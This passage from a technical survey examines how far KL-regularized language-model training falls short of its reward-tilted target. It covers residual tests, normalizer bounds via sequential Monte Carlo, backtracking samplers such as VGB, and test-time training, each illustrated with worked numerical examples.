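Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered the model's accuracy in some subjects. Accuracy fell from 27.25 to 23.61 percent in law and from 38.06 to 32.55 percent in history, whereas AuxDPO raised it to 34.50 and 47.41 percent. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model gives the better response a higher score, training Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback improved its result by 32.4 percent with AuxDPO and 14.3 percent with DPO. IPO did slightly better than AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro after training the smaller Llama-3.2-1B on UltraFeedback.

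Some of the evidence fits the misspecification account. Gopalan and colleagues varied the share of trainable weights in smaller models and found that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last block or a rank-4 adapter within it. Training so few weights should make a target harder for the policy to represent.

But AuxDPO's advantage remained with all 8 billion weights trainable, where misspecification on the training data is implausible. The training set, 80% of MMLU-Pro, has about 9,600 pairs, or 19,200 responses. A model with 8 billion weights can fit any rewards on those responses to first order, unless their score vectors are linearly dependent. If the vectors are independent, the adjustments must all be zero to satisfy the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The softer penalty used for large models allows nonzero adjustments. These may act mainly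 as slack, reducing the influence of comparisons that are mislabelled or hard to fit.

AuxDPO's lead over DPO was also larger when the training and test data came from different sources (12 percentage points) than when they came from the same one (5 points). Projection error concerns the fit to the training comparisons, so a bigger benefit on unfamiliar data looks more like better generalization. The tests included no policy trained by RL, so they can't show whether AuxDPO moved the model towards the RL solution, as it should in theory. The results are good evidence that AuxDPO is a better loss than DPO for these models, but weak evidence that misspecification was the reason. A useful control would train with the same number of adjustable variables but confine them to random directions. If that worked as well, correcting the projection would not explain the gains.

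## Measuring the shortfall in a trained language model

Most of the experiments described so far report rewards, accuracies or win rates, which don't show how far a policy is from its tilted target. Measuring that distance takes four steps: fix the target exactly, test the policy without the normalizer, estimate or bound the normalizer, and retrain copies of the network on single prompts. The first two steps take little more compute than an ordinary evaluation, but the last two can take a great deal for prompts that the reference policy rarely answers well.

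### Fixing the target

The experimenter needs the reference policy, the reward as applied in training, $\beta$, and the prompts with their frequencies. The sampling settings also matter, because common methods such as top-k sampling distort the model's distribution. Kim, Thonet and colleagues therefore sampled at temperature 1 without cutting off improbable tokens.

Conventions for $\beta$ differ. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the reward by $\beta$, so its $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the one used here. Some trainers limit the KL divergence from the reference policy instead of setting a penalty weight. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that a limit on the average divergence over prompts corresponds to a single penalty weight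 for all of them. If each prompt has its own limit, as in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024), the penalty weight and the $\beta$ that defines the target generally differ from prompt to prompt.

### A test that needs no normalizer

Taking logarithms in the formula for the tilted target gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

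The left side is the target's implicit reward. It differs from the true reward only by $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt. For a trained policy, define the *residual*

$$u(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - r(x,y)$$

If the policy matches the target, the residual is constant across responses to the same prompt. A researcher can check this by sampling several responses, scoring them, and computing their log-probabilities under the two models.

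For the best shared policy in the two-prompt case, with $\beta = 1$, the residuals are as follows:

| Prompt | Response | Implicit reward | Reward | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (80 percent) | A | 0.256 | 1 | −0.744 |
| 1 | B | −0.344 | 0 | −0.344 |
| 2 (20 percent) | A | 0.256 | 0 | 0.256 |
| 2 | B | −0.344 | 1 | −1.344 |

The two residuals differ by 0.4 on the common prompt and by 1.6 on the rare one. An exact policy would have a residual of −0.620 in every row.

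The spread of the residuals also gives a rough estimate of the loss. Write $\bar u(x)$ for their average over the policy's own samples. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[e^{-(u(x,y) - \bar u(x))/\beta}\Big] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\theta}(u)}{2\beta^2}$$

The approximation gives 0.018 nats for prompt 1 and 0.293 for prompt 2, compared with exact values of 0.018 and 0.309. It is reliable only when the residuals vary by less than about $\beta$. When they vary more, a few responses with very low residuals dominate the exponential average, and the sample may not include any of them.

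A plot of implicit reward against reward helps explain a failed test. If each prompt's points lie on a line, and all the lines have the same slope but it isn't 1, the policy is optimal for a different $\beta$ than the one assumed, perhaps because the trainer rescaled the rewards. In the two-prompt case, the slope is 0.6 on prompt 1 and −0.6 on prompt 2, so no single change of $\beta$ could explain both.

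A policy can also pass the test while missing most of the target. If it produces only some of the good responses, but in the right proportions, every response it samples has the same residual. The test should therefore also include responses from the reference policy and any known good answers from elsewhere, because the missing responses will have much lower residuals than the others.

### Estimating the normalizer from reference samples

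To turn the residuals into a shortfall, we need $\log Z(x)$. Rearranging the identity from the first section gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \log Z(x) - \frac{J_x(\pi_\theta)}{\beta}$$

The second term is easy to estimate because $J_x(\pi_\theta)$ is the average of $-u$ over the policy's samples. The estimate becomes more precise as the policy approaches the target, where $u$ is the same for every sample.

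The normalizer $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses. We can estimate it by averaging over $N$ sampled responses, which works if good responses are common but fails if they are rare. For example, the reference policy answers the prompt from the first section correctly 1 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, a correct answer contributes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and a wrong one contributes 1, so the true value of $\log Z$ is 5.40. In 64 draws, there is a 53 percent chance of seeing no correct answer, which gives an estimate of 0 for $\log Z$. One correct answer gives 5.84 and two give 6.54, so no sample of this size gives an estimate close to the true value.

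The average of these estimates is about 2.9, well below 5.40. Jensen's inequality guarantees that the estimates are too low on average, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The shortfall therefore looks smallest on the prompts where good answers are rarest. An untrained policy has a shortfall of 5.30 nats on this prompt, but more than half of all 64-draw samples would give an estimate at or slightly below zero.

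The number of draws must be well above $e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$, which here is about 95. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, study an estimate of the divergence in this exponent that uses only the rewards of the draws:

$$\hat D_N = \sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i \log(N \lambda_i), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r(x,y_j)/\beta}}$$

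The estimate's expected value provably exceeds the true divergence by at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, for any number of draws, even with unbounded rewards. A numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess may be only about 0.15 nats. If the estimate averages 6 nats, the target is therefore at least 5.3 nats from the reference policy, and a few hundred draws won't be enough to estimate the normalizer.

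The guarantee does not prevent the estimate from being far too low, and the estimate can never exceed $\log N$. For the prompt with a 1 percent success rate, the true divergence is 4.56 nats, but with $N = 64$ the estimate is at most $\log 64$, or 4.16. A sample with one correct answer gives 4.13, which is so close to the maximum that it should warn us the estimate may be too low, but a sample with no correct answers gives 0 and no such warning. The estimate also measures how far the target is from the reference policy, not how far the trained policy is from the target.

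Phan and colleagues also prove that the output distribution of soft best-of-$N$, which draws $N$ reference responses and picks one with probability $\lambda_i$, is never further from the reference policy in KL divergence than the target is. Using these picks as samples from the target could therefore understate the tilt. With 64 draws on the same prompt, soft best-of-$N$ answers correctly about 47 percent of the time, compared with 99.6 percent for the target.

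### Bounds from below and above

A single estimate of $\log Z(x)$ does not reveal its own error, but a lower and an upper bound together do. Draw $K$ responses from any distribution $q$ that can produce every response, and weight each by

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{q(y)}$$

Zhao and colleagues use two bounds on the normalizer, which in their simplest form are

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1, \dots, y_K \sim q}\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^K w(y_i)\right] \;\leq\; \log Z(x) \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi^*,\; y_2, \dots, y_K \sim q}\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^K w(y_i)\right]$$

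The upper bound differs only in replacing one of the $K$ responses with an exact sample from the target. That sample usually has a high reward, so the average usually includes at least one good response. Both bounds approach $\log Z(x)$ as $K$ grows. For the prompt with a 1 percent success rate, using the reference policy as $q$, the lower bound is 2.9 and the upper bound is 6.2 with 64 responses. With 1,000 responses, both are within about 0.05 nats of $\log Z(x)$, which is 5.40. Subtracting $J_x(\pi_\theta)/\beta$ from both gives bounds on the shortfall.

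The trained policy can also serve as $q$, in which case $\log w$ is simply $-u/\beta$. With $K = 1$, the lower bound on the shortfall is then zero, and the upper bound is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[u(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}[u(x,y)]\Big)$$

The sum of the reverse and forward KL divergences is 0.034 nats for prompt 1, about twice the true shortfall. Computing it requires exact samples from the target but not the target's normalizer.

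Getting those exact samples is often the hardest part. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues on stories that a classifier rates as almost certainly toxic, rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Exact samples are easier to get when the task is to write a passage that leads into a given continuation and the target is the reference model's distribution over such passages. If that model writes both the passage and the continuation, the passage is an exact target sample for that continuation. This method doesn't work for a learned reward model, so if rejection sampling also fails, only the lower bound is available.

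*Sequential Monte Carlo* makes better use of a fixed number of draws by selecting among unfinished responses:

1. Start $K$ responses and extend each by one token.
2. Score each prefix with a *twist function*, a network that estimates the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's continuations. The logarithm of this average times $\beta$ is the soft value from the third section.
3. Weight each response by how much the new token raised its score, correcting for the distribution that supplied the token.
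4. Copy responses with high weights and drop those with low ones, then return to the first step.
5. At the last token, use the true reward instead of the twist function.

The product of the average weights from all the steps estimates $Z(x)$. Because the last step uses the true reward, the estimate is correct on average even with a poor twist function, though it will be noisy. For the upper bound, one of the $K$ responses is an exact target sample, and the procedure always keeps a copy of it.

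In the toxic-story experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a model with 33 million parameters and one opening, "Once upon a time, there was a". Plain sampling from this model generally produced no story toxic enough. Copying and dropping partial stories according to their twist scores brought the two bounds together with enough samples. Choosing the tokens with the twist function brought them together with far fewer samples, and copying and dropping then made no visible difference.

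### Closeness without the normalizer

A policy that earns nearly as much reward as possible for its KL divergence from the reference policy must be close to the target. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues prove this for a single prompt. Let $\pi^*$ be the tilted target whose divergence from the reference policy is exactly $\Delta$. If a policy's divergence is at most $\Delta$ and its expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the target's, then

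$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}$$

The proof subtracts one policy's value from the other's. On prompt 1 of the two-prompt case, the target has an expected reward of 0.731 and the shared policy 0.646, so the bound is 0.085 nats. The true shortfall is only 0.018 nats, because the shared policy also stays closer to the reference policy and the bound does not include that difference.

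The paper later assumes that tokens are independent and that reward adds up over tokens, which is unrealistic for language models. It needs these assumptions to show that best-of-$N$ approaches the tilted target for long responses, but not for the bound above. The bound's main limitation is that $\varepsilon$ compares the policy with the true optimum, so beating every other trained model does not show that $\varepsilon$ is small, since all of them may fall short. The factor $1/\beta$ also makes small differences in reward matter. When $\beta$ is 0.01, a policy within 0.02 of the best reward could still be 2 nats from the target.

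Best-of-$n$ also can't safely stand in for the unknown optimum. Mroueh bounds its distance from the optimum for finite $n$ when rewards lie between $-M$ and $M$. With $M = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, this bound is always at least 5.9 nats, although the optimum itself is at most 2 nats from the reference policy.

### Retraining on one prompt at a time

The steps so far measure the total shortfall. To separate the amortization gap from the approximation gap, the experimenter has to train copies of the network on one prompt each, as the second section outlined. Test-time training does the same to improve answers, but here the experimenter does it only to measure the gaps.

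1. Choose prompts from both the common and the rare parts of the training mix. Taking equal numbers from each and reweighting afterwards gives better coverage of rare prompts than sampling in proportion to frequency.
2. Train copies on each chosen prompt, starting from the shared policy and from the reference policy. Keep the reward, $\beta$, the reference policy and the set of trainable weights the same as in the shared run.
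3. Draw fresh responses from the better copy and from the shared policy, and subtract the shared policy's average of $-u$ from the copy's. This is the value gained. The normalizer cancels, so the gain doesn't depend on how well the earlier steps estimated it.
4. Use the bounds on $\log Z(x)$ to find how far the copy itself is from the target, which estimates the approximation gap.

In the two-prompt case, the copies gain 0.018 and 0.309, and the average of these gains, weighted by frequency, is the amortization gap of 0.0758. Detecting the smaller gain takes a fair number of responses, because the standard deviation of $u$ under the shared policy is 0.19 on prompt 1. The standard error is 0.006 with 1,000 responses and 0.002 with 10,000.

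Training small adapters instead of full copies saves compute but can bias the result. If the shared run trained all the weights, the adapters may be unable to match policies that the full network could, which would make the approximation gap look too large and the amortization gap too small. The copies can also fail where the shared run failed, since a correct answer that appears once in 1,000 samples is just as rare for a copy. Kim, Thonet and colleagues handled a similar problem with a "warm start". They added an instruction to the prompt that made successes more common, fine-tuned the model on the successful texts without the instruction, and only then began training towards the target. A copy could start the same way, as long as it finishes on the original objective.

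A copy also trains on its prompt far more often than the shared run did, for example 500 times instead of four, so part of the gain comes from extra training. The longer shared run from the second section is the thorough control for this. A control that needs less compute is to train copies on groups of 1, 5 and 50 prompts, with the same number of visits to each prompt. If shared weights cause the shortfall, the shortfall per prompt should grow with group size, and grow fastest when the group contains similar prompts that need different responses. But slow learning of a faint feature would produce the same pattern, so the larger groups also need a longer run.

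### Distances that researchers have measured

No published study appears to have compared training one language model across all prompts with training separately for each prompt under the same KL-regularized reward. Several studies have measured the distance from a trained model to an explicit target, though most used only one target.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring this shortfall. They trained policies with PPO, which minimizes reverse KL here, and with *distributional policy gradients* (DPG), which minimizes forward KL by weighting samples by how much more probable they are under the target. In the first task, the target multiplied the probability of a story by a classifier's probability that it was toxic. This is a tilted target with $\beta = 1$ and the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the reward. The second task had the same form but targeted one-star reviews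 that begin "I bought this". In the third, the policy wrote 15 tokens to lead into a given 10-token continuation, and one network had to handle every continuation.

| Task | Number of targets | Method | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 1 | PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| Toxic stories | 1 | DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| One-star reviews | 1 | PPO | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| One-star reviews | 1 | DPG | 0.72 | 0.57 |
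| Leading into a continuation | 2,000 | PPO | 19.37 | 14.07 |
| Leading into a continuation | 2,000 | DPG | 13.27 | 4.90 |

The first two tasks each have one prompt and one target, so neither can have an amortization gap across prompts. PPO still ended about 1 nat from its target in both. A shortfall of this size in a language model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that sharing weights across prompts is the cause.

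The third task does involve amortization. The continuation acts as the prompt, the reward is its log-probability given the 15 tokens, and $\beta$ is 1. The PPO row thus measures the total shortfall of one language-model policy that serves many tilted targets, averaged over 2,000 of them. But the shortfall can't all come from sharing weights, because DPG reached a lower reverse KL than PPO, even though PPO was the method trained to minimize it. Provided that both methods trained the same weights, at least 6 of PPO's 19 nats are an optimization gap. DPG trained on exact target samples, while PPO learned only from its own. Nobody trained a separate network for each continuation, so the other 13 nats could be any mixture of the gaps. The model was also tiny by current standards, so 19 nats over 15 tokens is weak evidence about the shortfall of a large model with an ordinary reward.

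Kim, Thonet and colleagues measured the distance to a distribution over 30-token texts that contain the word "amazing". Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, writes such a text about once in 435 attempts. With a strict filter, reverse KL is infinite for any model that ever breaks the rule, so they used forward KL. They prove that it splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(g, \pi) = \mathrm{KL}(g, \pi_{\text{pass}}) - \log(\text{share of } \pi\text{'s texts that pass})$$

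where $g$ is the filtered distribution and $\pi_{\text{pass}}$ is the trained model's distribution over the texts that pass. The first part measures whether the model spreads its probability correctly among good texts, and the second measures how often it fails. The untrained model is 6.07 nats from $g$, all of it from failures. After DPG training with a warm start, the first part was 0.633 nats, and 41.6 percent of the texts passed. If both figures describe the same training run, the total is about 1.5 nats.

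They also tried a crude sampler that appends "amazing" as the last token whenever the word hasn't appeared. Its samples always contain the word, but it is 6.06 nats from $g$, about as far as the untrained model. A perfect reward therefore does not show that a policy is near its target. Like the first two tasks of Zhao and colleagues, this task has a single target. In a second experiment, they trained one model on five sad story openings that needed happy endings, but they did not compare it with separate models trained for each opening.

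The doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) measures the forward KL between target distributions and GPT-2 models with 117 million parameters. The targets include distributions over texts that contain "WikiLeaks" or that a classifier rates as positive, and each training run had one target. The thesis compares DPG with KL-penalized RL, but it measures every distance to DPG's target. KL-penalized RL has a different target, the reward-tilted distribution, so its distance to DPG's target is not its shortfall.

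The same chapter has good evidence that an optimization gap can arise with only one target. Korbak reduced the noise in DPG's gradient by subtracting a constant, which leaves the average gradient and the optimum unchanged. With batches of 256 samples, the modified method made half of the model's texts contain "amazing" after a million samples, while the original never reached half. A later chapter extends DPG to translation, summarization and code by training one network to approximate a separate target for each input and estimating a normalizer for each target. An amortization gap can arise in this setting, but the average divergence that the method minimizes doesn't separate the error due to sharing weights from other errors.

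### How the measurement can mislead

Unfinished training is the easiest problem to mistake for an amortization gap. In the faint-feature case from the fourth section, the residual test, the normalizer and the single-prompt copies would give nearly the same numbers for a policy trained for 100 gradient steps as for one that can't distinguish the prompts. The only way to tell the two apart is to continue the shared training run.

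The evaluation must also use the same reward as training. If the trainer clipped all scores at 2, two responses with raw scores of 3 and 5 received the same reward, so the target keeps their odds from the reference policy. Evaluating with raw scores would produce a difference of 2 between their residuals and wrongly attribute it to the policy. Length adjustments cause similar errors. If training subtracted 0.001 per token, two answers with equal raw scores but a 500-token difference in length had applied rewards 0.5 apart. When $\beta$ is 0.1, leaving out the adjustment would produce an apparent error of 5 in the log-odds of a policy that matched its target exactly. Plotting the residuals against raw score and length should reveal both mistakes.

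Some trainers reset the reference policy to the current policy partway through a run. If the policy reaches its target both before and after the reset, training has applied the tilt twice, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{2r/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference policy. On the two-response prompt with $\beta = 1$, the policy gives A a probability of 0.881. It appears to overshoot the target computed from the original reference policy, with a shortfall of 0.067 nats, although its shortfall from the current target is zero. The evaluation has to use the reference policy from the last reset, so the trainer needs to save that policy.

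Averages can hide the prompts where sharing weights does the most harm. A type of prompt that makes up 1 percent of the data and has a shortfall of 5 nats adds only 0.05 nats to the average, and a random sample of 50 prompts has a 61 percent chance of including none of them. If good answers to these prompts are also rare, the estimates of their normalizers are likely to be too low, which makes the shortfall look smaller than it is. It is better to report the shortfall for each prompt or group of prompts, with both bounds, and to mark the prompts for which no exact target sample was available.

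## Reducing the shortfall, and whether to

A trainer who has measured the parts of the shortfall can choose a remedy for the largest. Some remedies improve the shared policy for all prompts, while others use extra computation on each prompt as it arrives.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training, or more samples per prompt | Optimization gap | Compute during training |
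| More trainable weights | Approximation and amortization gaps | Memory, and possibly a larger generalization gap |
| A different prompt mix | How the amortization gap falls on different prompts | A worse fit on prompts that lose weight |
| Sampling from the tilted target | The whole shortfall on the prompt at hand | Extra compute for every answer, and a reward that is available during use |
| Training on the one prompt | Everything except the approximation gap | A training run for every prompt |

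### Changing the shared policy

Making more weights trainable can't make the best achievable shared policy worse, but large adapters were sometimes less stable to train than small ones. AuxDPO corrects the loss without changing the policy class.

Changing the prompt mix moves the loss around. In the two-prompt case with one weight, users send prompt 1 four times as often as prompt 2. Training on equal numbers of the two prompts leaves the policy at the reference:

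| $\beta$ | Training mix | Value lost on prompt 1 | Value lost on prompt 2 | Average over real usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80/20 | 0.018 | 0.309 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 50/50 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.1 | 80/20 | 0.001 | 0.996 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 50/50 | 0.431 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

The equal mix helps the people who send prompt 2, but it raises the average loss, because the 80/20 mix already gave the lowest average for this policy class. If the class contains all the targets, the mix doesn't affect the optimum, but it can affect how fast training reaches it. With the second weight on a faint feature, equal frequencies would make training along the slow direction about 1.6 times as fast.

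### Sampling from the target for each prompt

A sampler can draw directly from the tilted target instead of from the shared policy, but it needs to compute the reward while the model is in use. The reward therefore can't come from a checker that compares responses with a known answer, because no known answer is available for a user's new question.

Best-of-$n$ is the simplest such method, though it only approximates the target. It also changes what training should aim for. Ordinary training raises the average reward of a single response, whereas the best of $n$ responses depends on the upper tail of the rewards (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026, *What should post-training optimize?*). Training has to cover many prompts and can draw only a few samples for each, while a deployed system can draw hundreds for a single prompt. Li, Qian and Mou therefore estimate the tail from the few training samples, assuming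 it is Gaussian, and extrapolate to the best of $n$. On instruction-following tasks, this gave better best-of-$n$ results than GRPO. Their objective has a KL penalty, but its reward term is the expected maximum of $n$ scores, so its optimum is not the tilted target.

Rejection sampling draws from the exact target, but it can require too many draws to be practical. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of draws grows with the largest ratio between a response's target probability and its reference probability. In one of the paper's examples, the reference policy writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the target excludes c. The ratio is 1.5 for each letter, so a response of 50 letters needs $1.5^{50}$ draws, or about 640 million. A sampler with the exact soft value of every prefix can instead reject one letter at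 a time, and needs to draw only about 75 letters in total.

Exact soft values are usually intractable, so a network has to estimate them. That network also uses one set of weights for all prompts, so some of the amortization problem moves from the policy to the value estimates.

### Small errors in long responses

Let $W = e^{V/\beta}$, where $V$ is the soft value of a prefix, and let $\hat W$ be a network's estimate of $W$. In the three-letter example, suppose that $\hat W$ is 10 percent too high whenever the last letter is *a*, and exact otherwise. A sampler that goes forward one letter at a time then chooses *a* with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. These small errors accumulate, and the resulting KL divergence reaches 0.11 nats after 100 letters and 1.1 nats after 1,000. Over the same range, the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that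 two distributions give to the same event, rises from about 0.19 to 0.55.

In another of their examples, the estimates arrive one token late. Each token is 0 or 1 with equal probability under the reference policy, and the target gives 1 a probability of 0.731 at every position. If $\hat W$ ignores the newest token, it contains useful information only about tokens the sampler has already written. It can't help the sampler choose the newest token, so the output is identical to the reference policy and loses 0.120 nats per token.

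Rohatgi and colleagues use this information by letting the sampler delete tokens. Their algorithm, VGB, is a random walk over unfinished and finished responses. At each step it stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it moves to a neighbouring response, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

$$\text{add token } s:\;\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x, y_{<t})\,\hat W(x, y_{<t}\,s), \qquad\qquad \text{delete the last token}:\;\; \hat W(x, y_{<t})$$

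Multiplying each weight by the reference probability of the current prefix gives adding a token and deleting it again the same weight, so in the long run the walk makes the two moves equally often. A finished response has only one neighbour. If the sampler uses the true reward at the end, the weight of that connection is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, the numerator of the tilted target. The walk's long-run distribution over finished responses is therefore exactly the target, even if the estimates for unfinished responses are wrong.

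The tea and coffee example from the third section shows how the correction works. The true values of $W$ at $\beta = 1$ are 2.55 after "green" and 1.34 after "black". Suppose the network estimates 2 for both. A forward-only sampler then writes "green" 50 percent of the time, whereas the target does so 65.5 percent of the time. When VGB moves from "green", it deletes the word 44 percent of the time. It deletes "black" 60 percent of the time, because the rewards of the finished responses are lower overall after "black". In the long run, 65.5 percent of VGB's finished responses begin with "green", as in the target.

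Errors in the estimates slow the walk down. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of the truth, about $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ steps are enough for a response of $H$ tokens, up to logarithmic factors. The walk may end on an unfinished response, so it needs about $H$ repeats, though a variant that stays longer at finished responses brings the total back to about $H^2$. When the estimates are accurate only on average, the bound on the number of steps grows like $H^5$, and the weaker guarantee is only that responses typical under the target do not become much too rare.

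In experiments with trained value networks, VGB came closer to the target than the forward-only sampler on the three-letter task, and its advantage grew with length. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for Python functions, the error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 with VGB and 92.2 without backtracking. The gains mostly required extra computation, although on a task with delayed estimates VGB found correct responses in less time than the forward-only sampler. To save time, these runs stopped at the first finished response, and Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the result. In the tea example, stopping at the first finished response would give "green" a probability of 0.58, which removes only about half of the error.

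Particle methods such as sequential Monte Carlo spread the risk over many partial responses instead. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) studies how accurate the estimates must be for this to work. Its analysis depends on the Bellman error, which is the disagreement between the estimate for a prefix and the average of the estimates one step later. For a response of $T$ steps, where a step may be a whole sentence, a Bellman error of order $1/T$ reduces the running time from exponential in $T$ to polynomial. Errors of $c/T$ at every step compound to a factor of at most about $e^c$, so this condition implies the constant-factor accuracy that VGB needs. The paper's bound on the running time of a plain particle method grows like $T^2$ and in inverse proportion to the permitted error, so cutting that error from 10 percent to 0.1 percent multiplies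 the bound by 100. The same cut only triples its bound for VGB, although that bound grows like $T^3$.

### Getting below quadratic cost

*The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2026) proves that backtracking's quadratic number of queries is nearly unavoidable in the worst case. The sampler can query the reference policy's probabilities and also value estimates that are exact for finished responses and within a constant factor $R$ for prefixes. If the estimates were exact for prefixes too, $n$ queries would be enough for a response of $n$ binary tokens. With a constant-factor error, no algorithm that makes substantially fewer than $n^2/\log^2 n$ queries can get within a total variation distance of 0.1 of every possible target. For 1,000 tokens, the error raises the number of queries needed from about a thousand to roughly tens of thousands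 or more.

In the proof, each target favours one value for the first token, and the estimates are chosen so that finding this value takes nearly $n^2$ queries. A sampler that doesn't find it gets the first token wrong too often. The result answers a question Hayes and Sinclair posed in 2010.

A sampler can do better if it knows beforehand that the target belongs to a particular set of distributions $\mathcal{F}$. Golowich and colleagues begin with a simple procedure that shows why:

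1. Average all the distributions in $\mathcal{F}$, and write a response from this average one token at a time.
2. After each token, compare the probability of the prefix under the average with the estimate of its probability under the target.
3. If the estimate is at least $2R$ times the average, discard every distribution that is incompatible with the estimate, and start again with the rest.
4. Once such discrepancies have become rare, use the average as the source for rejection sampling.

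Suppose $R$ is 2, the average gives a prefix a probability of 0.1, and the estimate is 0.4. The true probability is then at least 0.2, twice the average. At most half of the distributions can give the prefix at least twice the average probability, so the comparison eliminates at least half of them. Such an elimination can happen at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{F}|$ times.

Their full algorithm saves work by continuing from the prefix where it found a discrepancy and abandoning unpromising responses early. It needs about $n\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{F}|}$ queries, times the vocabulary size and factors that depend on $R$ and the desired accuracy. This is below $n^2$ when $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is well below $n^2$.

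Golowich and colleagues read the result as a model of test-time training. Their algorithm samples partial responses from a reference distribution and updates that distribution using feedback, much as test-time training updates the weights. The set $\mathcal{F}$ represents the restrictions an architecture imposes. If a network could change the probability of each response independently, feedback on one response would give no information about the others. Because responses share weights, feedback on a few can improve many. In this account, sharing weights across the responses to one prompt makes learning from feedback efficient, even though sharing them across prompts causes the amortization gap.

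The theory leaves out most of what makes test-time training hard in practice. It assumes that the target is in $\mathcal{F}$, so there is no approximation gap. It also counts queries but not computation, although its algorithm has to go through every member of $\mathcal{F}$. Even the 13-number adapter of Morris and colleagues, at 16 bits per number, has about $4 \times 10^{62}$ possible settings. In practice, test-time training follows gradients instead and may miss the best weights. The theory also doesn't model a policy that has already learned from other prompts, so it can't be used to predict how much is left to gain after shared training.

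Counting a network's possible settings also suggests that the theorem's bound is tighter for small updates. For the 13-number adapter, $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{F}|}$ is about 12. For 7 billion weights at 16 bits each, it is about 280,000, so even ignoring the other factors, the bound would improve on $n^2$ only for responses longer than that. But a small class is less likely to contain the target.

### Refining the result for one example

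Autoencoder researchers had already tried to undo the effects of sharing one encoder across examples by refining its output one example at a time. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2019) traces the approach to Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman (2017). The encoder proposes a mean and variance for an image, and a few steps of gradient ascent then improve them for that image alone. The decoder learns from the improved values, while the encoder still trains on its own output. Two papers from 2018 developed the idea. One trained the encoder and decoder through the refinement steps, so that the encoder learned to provide good starting points, and the other trained a network to produce the updates.

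Shu and colleagues also reused the intermediate distributions, which earlier versions discarded. The table compares the average log-likelihood of test images, in nats, after training with about ten refinement steps per image and with none.

| Images | No refinement | Refinement | Refinement, reusing intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | −89.83 | −89.65 | −88.80 |
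| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | −1733.86 | −1710.15 | −1699.44 |
| SVHN (house numbers, in greyscale) | −2202.90 | −2074.43 | −2059.62 |

Plain refinement helped a great deal on house numbers but very little on handwritten characters. On the characters, the refined distributions were hardly better than the encoder's own after the first 5,000 training steps, so there was little gap to close. These figures measure the trained decoder, so they include its adaptation to better inference as well as the gap.

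Test-time training applies the same idea to a language model's weights. On a prompt that wasn't in the training data, it can reduce the amortization, optimization and generalization gaps at the same time, so we can't tell from an improvement how much of the original shortfall came from sharing weights.

### Results from training on single problems

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) runs RL on one research problem at a time. It reports new best results on an Erdős problem about overlapping sets, on GPU programs that ran up to twice as fast as earlier ones, and on past programming contests, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The method is meant to find one excellent solution, whereas the tilted target is a distribution whose responses are good on average. A policy could therefore find an excellent solution and still be far from that target.

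*ThetaEvolve* (2025) compares RL on a problem with sampling alone, inside the same search procedure. RL did better with both models and on all four problems tested. The trained weights also did better than the original weights in a later search without further updates, so the gain did not come only from longer searching. An open model with 8 billion parameters improved the best-known bounds on two problems, including circle packing. The training reward included a penalty for repeating earlier programs, so even with a KL term the target would differ from the one the original score defines.

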